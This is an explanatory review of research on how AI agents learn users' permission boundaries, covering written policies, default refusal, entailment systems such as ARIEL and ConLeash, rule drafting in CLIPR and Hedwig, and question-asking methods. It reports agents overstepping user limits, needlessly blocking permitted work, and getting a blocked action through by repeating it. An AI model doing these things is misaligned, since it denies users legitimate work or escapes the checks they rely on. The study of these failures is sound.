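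The paper gives examples of both errors. Given a guideline against pouring liquids where that would be unsafe, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another of its rules didn't prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. For agents that write code, the model's rules caught 87.26% of risky programs. They missed some others because they protected only the files named in the examples and not similar ones. In driving, its rules prevented five of eight traffic violations. One rule limited the car's speed in fog and rain, but only in the fast lane.

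In newer results, Kang and colleagues made each company's policy more thorough by having GPT 5.4 turn it into a flowchart of required steps. During each conversation, a second copy of the model tracked the agent's place on the flowchart and told it what to do next. The average share of all tasks that the agent handled correctly four times out of four rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from the telecom provider, whose policy consists largely of ordered steps. Its share rose from 19% to 61%.

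The flowchart itself accounted for much of the difference. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 67.5% of tasks with the flowchart, but on only 35% when the second model worked from the original text. The system still enforces the policy only partly, because a model judges whether each step is complete and an agent can get a blocked action through by immediately repeating it.

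None of these tests involved a private person's own boundary. A company's policy is a long, carefully written document, whereas Patil and colleagues' participants mostly wrote three rules or fewer. A model can turn Ruth's few sentences into exact checks, but it can only guess at exceptions she left out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun recommend stating requirements more precisely to avoid rules like the ban on pouring, but that leaves the hard part to the user.

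### Forbidding whatever the policy leaves out

Supporters of written policy can reply that an incomplete policy can still be safe. If the agent may do only what the policy permits, a gap might block an action the user would have allowed, but it won't let the agent overstep. Yan's participants had the opposite default, so the five actions their rules didn't cover ran automatically, whereas an agent that refused by default would have taken none of them.

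Locaccino shared nothing unless a rule allowed it. The people who wrote their own rules were comfortable sharing in about 55% of cases, but their rules shared in only 36%. This 19-point gap is close to the 18% of decisions they were unhappy with, so nearly all of the errors seem to have been needless refusals. The default did keep people safe, but the needless refusals continued for all three weeks, even though people saw them every evening and could have fixed them with a new rule.

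Most agents don't show their users a nightly list of the actions they held back, so needless blocks may go unnoticed. Wang, Li and Tian describe a similar problem, "silent over-blocking", in systems that distrust all unlabelled data. Blocks can also do more harm with an agent than with a location app, because an agent that can't take one necessary step may fail at the whole task, while a friend who can't see where someone is can send a message.

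Whether a policy should refuse every action it doesn't mention depends on how many of those actions the user would accept. If wrongly allowing an action is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking one, for instance, refusing them all is better than allowing them all unless the user would accept more than 90% of them.

Refusing by default also can't protect her from a rule that permits too much. If she lets the agent delete receipts and forgets about warranties, the rule covers the laptop receipt and the agent may delete it. Frequent blocks make such rules more likely, because a user may choose "always allow" to get on with the task. Wang, Li and Tian found only two products with any way to narrow permissions after granting them.

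Ruth can set different defaults for different actions. She could forbid every deletion that her policy doesn't mention but let the agent archive any message, since she can always move an archived message back.

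## Turning past decisions into rules the user can check

Ruth can decide about one receipt in a second, but she would find it hard to write a rule that covers all her receipts. She would find it no easier to work out what her agent has learned by reading through hundreds of her past answers. Combining examples with rules could spare her both tasks. She would keep answering questions about particular messages, the system would derive rules from her answers, and she would only have to read and correct the rules.

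The PeopleFinder location-sharing study supports dividing the work this way. Its users were better at judging single disclosures than at writing rules, but Sadeh doubted that they would understand a policy a machine had learned for them. A rule drafted by an agent could also settle more decisions than a rule the user writes from scratch. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. After Ruth has approved 30 newsletter deletions, an agent could propose a rule that lets it delete newsletters without asking.

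### How one decision can settle another

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIEL, a system that decides whether an agent may share a user's data. ARIEL looks for an earlier decision that entails the new one, meaning that anyone who made the earlier decision would have to make the new one to be consistent.

ARIEL describes each request by five fields: the type of data, whom the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the purpose or condition. The data is always about the user, so a language model sorts only the possible values of the other four fields into levels. Level 1 holds the least sensitive data, the senders with the most authority, the most trusted recipients, and the conditions with the strongest safeguards, so a higher level always means a riskier request. The model relies first on the user's own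 decisions and uses general norms for whatever those decisions don't cover. For example, if a user shares something with their parents but refuses an otherwise identical request involving friends, the model puts parents on a lower level than friends.

When a new request arrives, ARIEL finds the earlier requests that differ from it in at most one field. The model looks up the levels of the two differing values, and a fixed rule does the rest. If R is the new request, R′ is an earlier one, and R ≤ R′ means that R is no riskier than R′ in any field, then

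approval of R′ entails approval of R if R ≤ R′, and

refusal of R′ entails refusal of R if R′ ≤ R.

In the paper's example, a user has let the agent give a bank their full Social Security number to open a checking account. The bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. Part of the number is less sensitive than the whole, so the approval carries over. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who would give a bank four digits may not want to give it all nine. Refusals carry over in the opposite direction:

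| Earlier decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Part of the number | Approve |
| Approved part of the number | The full number | Escalate |
| Refused part of the number | The full number | Refuse |
| Refused the full number | Part of the number | Escalate |

If several earlier decisions apply and they conflict, ARIEL goes with the majority. It escalates if there is a tie or if no earlier decision applies.

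The same logic could work for Ruth's mail, with deleting ranked as riskier than archiving, and messages ranked by importance, from client emails down to receipts and then newsletters. If the agent is about to delete a receipt, none of the four decisions in her log determines whether it may. She has let it archive a receipt, but archiving is less risky than deleting. She has let it delete a newsletter, but a newsletter is less important than a receipt. She refused to let it delete the client's email, but that email is more important than a receipt. The agent therefore has to ask her, whereas a language model predicting from the same log would have to guess. Her refusal would also rule out deleting a signed contract, if contracts rank above client emails.

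### How well entailment works

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on answers from two existing surveys. In one, people judged whether a smart-home assistant should share their data with recipients such as housemates or advertisers. In the other, people judged transfers of student data, such as a professor telling parents about poor grades. For each person, 60 answers served as the history and another 10 as new requests. The smart-home survey supplied 5,000 new requests from 500 people, who approved 35% of them, and the education survey supplied 3,020 from 302 people, who approved 46%.

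The researchers compared ARIEL with four ways of prompting a language model. The first prompt had the model use its own sense of general norms, the second gave it a list of norms from the surveys, and the third gave it the user's 60 earlier decisions, as in plain in-context prediction. The fourth also gave it those decisions, but let it answer "undetermined". They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all leading models in 2025, and a much smaller one, Gemma 3 4B.

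Personal history made a large difference. On the smart-home requests, GPT-5's F1 score for approvals was 27.1 when it relied on its own sense of norms and 79.0 when it had the user's decisions. (F1 is the F-score described earlier, here out of 100.)

The paper's headline figure, a 40.6% cut in error, comes from GPT-5 on the education requests. ARIEL's F1 score for approvals was 84.8, against 74.4 for in-context prediction with the "undetermined" option. Error here means the shortfall from a perfect score, which fell from 25.6 to 15.2. For refusals, the F1 score rose from 83.2 to 89.2.

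This comparison flatters ARIEL, because the scores leave out escalated requests. ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and escalated the other 47%, while the method it was up against escalated only 2%. On the smart-home requests, ARIEL escalated about 24%. A fairer test is how plain in-context prediction did on the requests that ARIEL decided, which Flemings and colleagues also report. These are the F1 scores for approvals:

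| Requests and model | Decided by ARIEL | Plain prediction, all requests | Plain prediction, same requests as ARIEL | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 76% | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 69.9 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| Education, GPT-5 | 53% | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
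| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

On the same requests, the two methods perform almost equally for the smart home, and ARIEL is modestly better for education. With GPT-5, the education scores imply about 202 errors in 1,603 decisions for ARIEL and 224 for plain prediction. Most of ARIEL's headline gain therefore came from choosing which requests to decide.

That choice is still valuable, because language models rarely flagged questions that a user's history didn't settle, and the requests that ARIEL escalated were harder. For education approvals, plain prediction with GPT-5 scored 65.3 on the escalated requests and 82.0 on the rest. A model's confidence score might identify the hard cases equally well, but Flemings and colleagues didn't test ARIEL against a confidence threshold that escalated the same share of requests.

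ARIEL's lead over in-context prediction was largest with the small model, at 13 points on the smart-home requests and 17 on education, which matters for agents that run on a user's own device. However, the comparison on identical requests didn't include that model. In a test with Gemini, cutting the smart-home history from 60 decisions to 20 also lowered ARIEL's score for approvals by only 3.4%, compared with 8.8% for in-context prediction with the "undetermined" option. But with the shorter history, ARIEL decided substantially fewer requests, because fewer past requests differed from the new one in only one field.

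The surveys were one-off questionnaires that didn't mention AI agents, and the researchers dropped neutral answers from the smart-home survey. The F1 score also weights oversteps and needless blocks equally, so it can't show whether ARIEL made fewer of the errors that matter most.

### When the user doesn't share the ordering

Even with GPT-5, ARIEL got about 8% of its smart-home decisions and 13% of its education decisions wrong. The rule is simple enough to check by hand, so the errors usually come from its inputs. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's errors on the smart-home requests. In ten, the model put values in the wrong order. Typically, someone such as a housemate had appeared only once or twice in the user's history, so the model had little evidence of how far the user trusted them. In another five, the order was reasonable but the model put a value on the wrong level.

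Coarse levels also risk extending an approval to data the user didn't mean to share. In the paper's example, one user's data has six levels, with "contact information and social connections" together on level 4. ARIEL treats everything on a level as equally sensitive, so if this user lets a restaurant have their phone number for a booking, the approval also covers telling the restaurant who their friends are.

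One ordering per field may not be enough either. Flemings and colleagues describe someone who is more protective of their income than of their Social Security number with a parent, but more protective of the number with a friend. And some boundaries don't follow any ordering. Ruth might let her agent forward a whole email thread to a colleague but object to it forwarding only the last message, which discloses less but sounds rude without the rest.

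In the remaining five errors, the user's own decisions conflicted. One person refused to let a finance app use their bank details to make transactions, then approved the same request when no purpose was given. ARIEL followed its rule and refused, which contradicted the person's answer. Conflicts can also lead ARIEL to overstep, since two applicable approvals override one refusal. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could escalate whenever earlier decisions conflict, which would be the better default for anything the user can't undo.

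An entailment check also covers only one request at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a file to an approved recipient. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent built the file from data the user had said must never be sent out. Even a sound precedent for sending files to this person would wrongly allow the request.

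### Orderings based on containment

A designer can avoid much of the guessing by using orderings that are closer to facts. For example, a folder contains its files whatever the user thinks of them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system built on this idea. ConLeash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier approval covers a new action only if the action is within the approval's limits on all four. Permission to read and write covers reading alone, but permission to delete doesn't cover writing, because neither contains the other.

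The user also chooses how far each approval extends. When an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, ConLeash can offer to allow searches of one file or of the whole folder. If the user picks the folder, later searches inside it go ahead, but a search of the home directory prompts a new question. The system also tracks sensitive data through later steps, so it can stop an agent from compressing a private file and emailing the archive, the kind of chain Hossain and colleagues worry about.

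On 984 test sequences, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless actions and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the user's approval. In 50 real work sessions from six developers, it caught 278 of 291 such actions. But both tests used ConLeash's own orderings to define what went beyond an approval. They show that the system applies its orderings reliably, but they don't show whether users agree with those orderings. For example, ConLeash ranks the public internet above a private network, so approval to reach the internet can also cover the private network. Many people who let an agent browse the web would not want it on their employer's internal servers.

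An assistant most needs the user's judgment when it extends a rule beyond the original case. Yan describes another system, Janus, whose assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. In tests of Janus with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one.

### From a conversation to a numbered list

ARIEL and ConLeash keep their rules in a form that suits software, while CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), uses a language model to write rules in ordinary English. CLIPR starts with about ten sample tasks without answers. It looks for differences between the options that might matter to the user, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks the user about those it can't yet resolve. It then turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always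 serve drinks cold", which a model consults for each later decision.

The researchers tested CLIPR with simulated users on three sets of household tasks, averaging over four language models. Several options were acceptable in each task, but only one matched the user's preferences:

| What the model had to go on | Kitchen tasks | Tidying | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from a conversation (CLIPR) | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
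| The transcript of a conversation (GATE) | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Rules from examples with answers (TidyBot) | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Examples with answers | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| Nothing about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

Rules worked better than the raw transcript in all three. Rules drawn from examples alone did much worse at fetching objects, where users ranked brands and snacks in an order that ten or so examples would rarely reveal. Part of CLIPR's lead may come from being able to revise its rules in response to feedback during the test, which the other methods in the table could not do.

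CLIPR looks for a problem with its rules when its accuracy on the latest batch of tasks falls well below its average, by 1.5 standard deviations in most of the experiments. For example, if accuracy has averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a batch below 79% triggers a check. CLIPR may then ask the user a question and draft a revision, but it adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this test rejected 25 of the 33 proposed revisions. Ruth's agent could run the same test on her log before showing her a rule. A draft that let it delete any message older than a year would fail if she had ever refused to let it delete one that old.

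These preferences concern drinks and cupboards, where a wrong guess is not an overstep. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a boundary. It describes a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's approvals, refusals and corrections. A statistical model scores each proposed change on 13 features, including its size and how often the developer has refused similar ones. In the demonstration, the agent made changes scoring above 0.90 silently, made those between 0.20 and 0.90 with a note in the summary, and asked only about those below 0.20. If the score is a realistic probability of approval, acting at 0.20 makes sense only when an overstep is at most a quarter as bad as a needless block. Developers can also add firm limits, which software enforces separately.

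The only evaluation used invented histories and 11 changes to a small program. For a simulated cautious developer, another model judged that four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about those four and two others, while Claude Code, given the developer's wishes in an instruction file, asked about two. For a permissive developer who didn't need to be asked anything, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none.

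Hedwig lets developers inspect what it has learned, but much of that is a list of weights. By the paper's definition, increasing a weight makes Hedwig more likely to go ahead without asking. Yet the weight on risky types of change went up for the cautious developer, who refuses such changes. That looks backwards, and few users would spot it. They would notice a sentence such as "I can change public functions without asking" far more easily.

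### What a confirmation is worth

Showing Ruth a list of rules lets her reject a wrong one, and her agreement is a form of consent that a prediction can't provide. Under Tang and colleagues' strict view, an inferred boundary never grants permission, but a rule she has knowingly accepted could. When a developer adds a rule in ordinary language, Hedwig displays its interpretation for the same kind of agreement before saving the rule.

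The user's approval of a drafted rule is stronger evidence that the rule is right if she usually notices mistakes. Suppose that 80% of drafted rules are right and that she accepts all of those. If she catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, an accepted rule has a 98% chance of being right. If she catches half, the chance is 89%, and if she catches one in five, it is 83%, barely above the original 80%. Once she accepts a rule, the agent would also stop asking about anything it covers, so a wrong rule can do more harm than an uncertain guess.

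None of these studies measured how often people catch a wrong rule, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's study of 30 people, 96.7% agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences, but the rules led to the right choice in only 84.0% of familiar kinds of task and 87.3% of unfamiliar ones. When simulated users supplied the answers for the same tasks, accuracy was 94.6% and 97.6%, so the model could nearly always apply a good list correctly. Some participants' lists were therefore probably wrong or incomplete, even though almost everyone endorsed them. However, the researchers scored every method against a fixed set of preferences, so participants may not have been judging the rules against their own tastes. The researchers also tested CLIPR with rules that contradicted the user, but simulated users gave the feedback that helped it recover,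 so no person had to find the fault.

In the paper's sample conversation, someone asks to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the resulting rule is to avoid it after lunch. A user skimming the list would probably miss this small error and then not get coffee at 1:30 pm.

Users may also not read the list. Before trying ConLeash in Li and colleagues' study, only three of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss them. With ConLeash, they chose a lasting rule in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under an ordinary prompt. These rules save interruptions and each had a limited scope, but the study doesn't show whether participants chose the scope they wanted or just the option that would stop the prompts. Users' sense of control is also a poor guide to how well they block unwanted actions. Yan's participants blocked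 about 40% of the actions that went beyond their request when they had set their own rules and about 60% when they approved every action, yet the two groups' ratings of control didn't differ reliably.

Since people judge cases better than rules, an agent could show the user examples of what a rule would do before asking her to confirm it. Along with the sentence "Delete receipts after 90 days", it could show Ruth a few messages the rule would delete, choosing the ones it is least sure about. She might overlook the problem when reading the sentence but notice it when she sees the receipt for her laptop. This would take longer than approving a list of rules, and it would work only if the agent picked the laptop receipt.

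Ruth will also need to correct rules after accepting them. Michael and Roesner found that few research systems let users edit or withdraw permissions they had already granted, though most of the commercial agents they examined did. Wu and colleagues also say a permission assistant needs to let users withdraw permissions and report its mistakes. In Hedwig, a developer can withdraw trust for one area of the code without erasing everything else the agent has learned. ARIEL can trace each answer to the earlier decisions behind it, so an interface could show Ruth which of her choices had led to a mistake.

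## How much of the user's time each method needs

Suppose Ruth also lets her agent shop for her, up to a price limit somewhere between $0 and $1,000. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it asks whether it may spend $500. If she says no, it asks about $250, and if she says yes to that, it asks about $375. Each answer halves the range that could contain the limit, so after seven questions the range is less than $8 wide.

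The agent could instead learn from whether she approves or refuses purchases at random prices. It would know only that her limit lies between the highest price she has approved and the lowest she has refused. After 200 answers, each of those prices is on average about 5 dollars from her limit, so the range between them is about 10 dollars.

Real purchases may not cover the whole range, though. If everything Ruth buys costs less than 50 dollars and her limit is 400, the agent will learn only that the limit is at least about 50, however many purchases she approves. But if Ruth knows her limit, she can write "Don't spend more than 400 dollars on anything."

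### Why choosing the question saves time

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use the same kind of problem to compare ways of learning. With n random examples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times the precision takes about ten times as many examples. With n well-chosen questions, it shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ, so ten times the precision takes only three or four more questions. For Ruth's limit, the numbers are:

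| Width of the remaining range | Random examples | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | About 20 | 4 |
| 10 dollars | About 200 | 7 |
| 1 dollar | About 2,000 | 10 |

The agent can save the user about as much time by asking about real purchases from a list. It sorts them by price and asks about the middle one, then repeats this with the half that could still contain the user's limit. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that log₂(m) + 1 answers can do as well as m labelled examples in this kind of problem, so 11 answers can replace 1,024 labelled examples.

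A user who knows the boundary can teach it with even fewer examples. Ruth could show the agent a 395-dollar purchase she would approve and a 405-dollar one she would refuse. Two examples are enough, however narrow the range has to be. Few people would think of teaching this way, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that the machine could explain which examples would help. This is of little use for a price limit, which Ruth could just state, but it might work for her receipts if she can recognize borderline cases without being able to describe the rule.

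These counts are for a single limit. If Ruth had a separate limit for each of ten kinds of purchase, the agent would need about 70 questions or 2,000 random examples, and she would have to write ten sentences. The counts also assume that the agent starts with no information about where the limit might be. A language model has already learned a good deal about what people tend to accept. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues' permission assistant improved so much after only one to four past tasks, and why ARIEL lost little accuracy when its history was cut from 60 decisions to 20.

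### When questions save less

*Active Learning* (2020) points out that halving works badly if the user makes mistakes. Suppose Ruth's limit is 400 dollars but she says yes to 500 by mistake. The agent then searches only between 500 and 1,000, and even if she answers the other six questions correctly, it ends up with a limit just above 500. If she gets one answer in ten wrong at random, she has a 48% chance of getting all seven right. The agent could ask each question three times and go with the majority, which raises the chance to 82% but takes 21 questions.

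Ruth may also be undecided. If she would approve a 380-dollar purchase on some days and not on others, asking again won't reveal a firm answer. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, explains that when answers are noisy enough, choosing which questions to ask is no better than using random examples. Zhu's solution is to let the system abstain when it is unsure, with a penalty slightly smaller than that for a random guess. The system can then learn from far fewer questions again, without assuming that the noise is low. An agent would abstain by escalating, so it could stop looking for an exact limit and refer every purchase between 350 and 450 dollars to Ruth. That saves her time while the agent is learning, but she will have to keep deciding those purchases herself.

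Some boundaries are slow to find even when every answer is correct. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives the example of an interval, where the user accepts everything between two points and nothing outside them. Suppose Ruth takes sales calls only during one stretch of her working week, which has 80 half-hour slots. If the stretch is a single slot, an agent that asks about one slot at a time may need 79 questions to find it, because each refusal rules out only one slot and the agent cannot halve the range.

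Ruth could shorten this search by volunteering one acceptable time. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) show in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* that one example from inside an interval makes halving work again, because the agent can then search for each end separately. Ruth's agent would need at most 12 more questions, however long the stretch is. They also note that people are often good at finding such examples. Someone building a hate speech filter can find examples with a quick web search, while a random batch of text may contain none.

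An agent also needs many questions when a user accepts almost everything. If Ruth would refuse one action in 200, an agent that asks about typical actions will need about 200 questions on average to find one she refuses. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a formula for one class of boundaries. In that formula, the number of questions needed to find a case on the rarer side grows in the same way, until such cases are too rare to matter for the accuracy required.

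Boundaries that weigh one thing against another can also be slow to learn. Ruth might accept a higher price if she has longer to return the item. On a chart of price against return period, her boundary could be a straight line. Wang and Dughmi show that choosing which real purchases to ask about may not help much with such a boundary. The purchases might lie along a curve where a straight line could separate any one of them from all the rest, so the agent would have to check them one by one. If the agent can ask about invented purchases that lie off the curve, halving works again.

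Researchers have often considered questions about invented cases impractical, because the cases can be unnatural or hard to interpret. A made-up price and return period are easy to understand, but a made-up email was likely to be nonsense. Language models have largely solved this problem, since they can write a realistic email about whatever the agent is unsure of.

### Learning without ever overstepping

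Most of these results let the learner make some errors of both kinds, blocking acceptable cases and permitting unacceptable ones. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter problem that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner sees only acceptable examples and can ask whether any other case is acceptable. It may block a small share of the acceptable cases, but it must never permit an unacceptable one.

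An agent can learn to stay within a price limit without asking anything, by never spending more than the highest price Ruth has approved. For a straight-line boundary that weighs two or more factors, no fixed number of approved examples guarantees that the agent will learn it, but the agent can learn it if it can also ask questions. This is a stronger reason to ask questions than saving time is.

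When a user accepts everything except one thing and the possibilities are unlimited, an agent may never find the exception by asking about one case at a time. Suppose Ruth would let her agent email anyone but a former business partner, and she has said yes to all 500 people it has asked about. The next person could still be the partner, so an agent that must never overstep can only email people she has already approved. Ruth could solve this by naming the partner in a written rule.

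The same example shows why an agent can be right long before it can be sure. If Ruth had no such exception, an agent that assumed this from the start would make no mistakes, but it would have to go through all her contacts to confirm that she had none.

### Five minutes with each method

Counting questions doesn't measure how long people take to answer them or how well they write rules. The savings from choosing which examples to ask about can also be small. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that active learning, which chooses the examples to label, improved results by only 1% to 4% over random selection when labels were scarce.

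Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared the methods in the GATE experiment, reported in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave 388 participants up to five minutes each to convey one of three things: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their views. Others answered yes-or-no or open-ended questions from GPT-4, or judged cases it invented. For articles only, two more groups labelled real examples, which the researchers chose either at random or to cover a range of topics.

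Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each one. The main score was the probability GPT-4 gave to each participant's actual answer, compared with its estimate before it knew anything about that participant. The researchers also tracked how quickly this score improved.

For articles, the model's questions worked significantly better than labelling examples, and the open-ended ones did particularly well. Yes-or-no questions also worked better than written paragraphs. For the ethics of stealing bread, all three kinds of question gave the model useful information, but the study was too small to show whether they were better than a paragraph. For email addresses, the paragraphs made the model's predictions slightly worse than having no information, and the only questions that clearly improved them were those that asked people to judge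 invented addresses.

One participant in the email group wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Software enforcing that rule would have blocked an address the participant considered valid. The participant evidently hadn't thought of university addresses until seeing one.

People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article group, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the ethics of stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Participants generally found writing at least as mentally demanding as the other methods, and they found labelling and yes-or-no questions especially easy. For these tasks, answering questions also often gave the model better information than writing did.

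The labelling groups may have done worse because they could only say yes or no to one article at a time, whereas an open-ended question can bring out a whole category of interests in one answer. The choice of articles seems a less likely cause, because Li and colleagues found no significant difference in a side test with simulated users among choosing articles at random, for variety, and because the model was unsure about them.

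The researchers used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind today's models. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes several later attempts to improve the questions, including STaR-GATE, which trains a model to seek information when a task is unclear. *TO-GATE* (2025) adds training that penalizes ineffective questions and did better than earlier methods on standard tests. However, GPT-4 generated the conversations, so the gain may not carry over fully to real people.

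Other systems try to stop asking questions sooner. *VISTA* (2026) uses expected information gain to choose survey questions and to decide when to stop. In CLIPR, Hyk and Saisubramanian let the language model end the conversation before the message limit.

How well better questions work still depends on what users are willing to say. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models summarized text for simulated users with hidden preferences. When the users volunteered comments instead of only answering questions, success rates rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. The models could follow preferences once users revealed them, so the hard part was finding them out. Real users rarely stay that engaged, according to the paper. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied real users and found that their responses to being questioned varied more from person to person than from task to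 task. A fixed number of questions would therefore be too many for some people and too few for others.

### Fifteen minutes to build a filter

GATE's participants wrote their paragraphs once, without seeing how the model interpreted them. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, gave people a chance to test and revise. They asked 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to remove unwanted comments. Each participant first labelled 100 real comments on videos about gun control, which served as the test. They then built a filter in three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

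- Labelling comments as "keep" or "remove", which trained a small conventional classifier. The system chose the comments it was least sure about.
- Writing rules that removed comments containing certain words, with exceptions if they wanted.
- Writing prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, with example comments if they wanted.

Precision here is the share of removed comments that the person did want removed, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. The table shows how far prompts were ahead of the other two methods, in percentage points, with an asterisk for differences that were statistically significant:

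| Prompts compared with | Time | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 5 minutes | +1.7 | +13.1* | +19.0* |
| Labelling | 10 minutes | +0.6 | +8.2 | +22.7* |
| Labelling | 15 minutes | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5* |
| Rules | 5 minutes | +2.1 | +3.1 | +27.7* |
| Rules | 10 minutes | +1.1 | −1.6 | +27.0* |
| Rules | 15 minutes | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2* |

The methods were about equally accurate but made different errors. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments. By the end, prompts caught roughly eight more of these than rules did. With accuracy about equal, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. If letting through an unwanted comment is like an overstep and removing a wanted one is like a needless block, prompts made about eight fewer oversteps and eight more needless blocks than rules. This difference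 favors prompts when oversteps are worse, but comparing accuracy alone would not reveal it.

Participants writing prompts reached, on average, 95% of their best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. Recall kept rising for rules and labelling but never caught up with prompts. Precision levelled off or fell for both prompts and rules because people tended to add new categories of unwanted comment, which took less thought than narrowing existing ones. Precision for labelling rose quickly in the first five minutes but started so low that it stayed behind.

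Spending more time on a written policy may not be enough to fix it. Some participants pasted examples into their prompts to make finer distinctions, and one complained that the model still didn't remove a comment she had copied in. An agent that follows a user's policy in the same way could repeat an action the user had listed as unacceptable.

The comparison favours prompts in two ways. First, only the prompts used a large language model, so some of their lead may come from the model rather than from the way people expressed their wishes. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a language model can make good use of past decisions too. Second, everyone had labelled 100 comments before timing began, which probably helped them work out what they wanted to say and may partly explain why written instructions did better here than in GATE.

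Participants reviewed an average of 133 comments when labelling, 127 when writing rules and 53 when writing prompts. Labelling therefore took about seven seconds per comment. At that pace, Ruth would need about 23 minutes to label the 200 random examples in the spending-limit problem and less than a minute to answer the seven chosen questions.

### When people found each method easiest

Participants found labelling the least mentally demanding and least frustrating method, although its filters caught fewer unwanted comments than filters made with prompts. It suited people who could recognize what they disliked but couldn't describe it, and frustrated those who had a clear rule in mind. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another worried that if the unwanted comments all happened to mention Texas, the system would learn to remove comments about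 Texas.

Prompts were easiest for people with clear and fairly general wishes, because they could describe a category without listing every word that might belong to it. Rules were easiest for a specific topic or event. One participant said she would use them to avoid news of a bombing that had affected her personally. Wang and colleagues also asked which method people would use in real life, and no method was clearly ahead.

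Ruth's boundaries vary in the same way. She could write "never email my former business partner" as a rule that software enforces, describe "anything about a legal dispute" to a language model, and answer questions about which receipts to keep. Using one method for all of them would take more of her time than choosing a method for each based on what she already knows about her wishes.

### Actions with serious consequences

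Both experiments concerned judgements about text, and mistakes did no lasting harm, so participants had little reason to think hard about rare cases. The scoring also weighted errors on trivial and important cases equally. Someone deciding whether an agent may transfer money would probably take more care, which could improve their instructions but would also take longer.

The finding that people leave things out of written instructions probably does carry over, because the omissions depend on what comes to mind when someone writes a rule. PeopleFinder's users had the same trouble with real location data. Higher stakes might make people try harder, but Ruth still might not remember her laptop's warranty.

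The accuracy results are much less useful for serious actions, because a test on 100 comments can't show that errors are rare. Ruth would have to check about 3,000 comparable actions without finding an overstep to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, by the same calculation that required 600 approvals in a row for a refusal rate below 0.5%. At seven seconds each, that would take her nearly six hours. Writing "ask me before any transfer" takes a few seconds, and if she makes ten transfers a month, answering the agent's questions at the same pace would take about 14 minutes a year.

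## Whether approvals show what the user wants

All of these counts assume that Ruth's answers show what she wants. If she approves a deletion because she is late for a meeting, her agent records the same "yes" as if she had read the message and decided she no longer needed it. Methods that learn from approvals usually treat both as evidence of her boundary. Salerno and colleagues object that people often approve requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with what they are doing. In their view, someone who repeatedly clicks "allow" hasn't asked the agent to make the same decision for them in future.

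### Approval rates in coding agents

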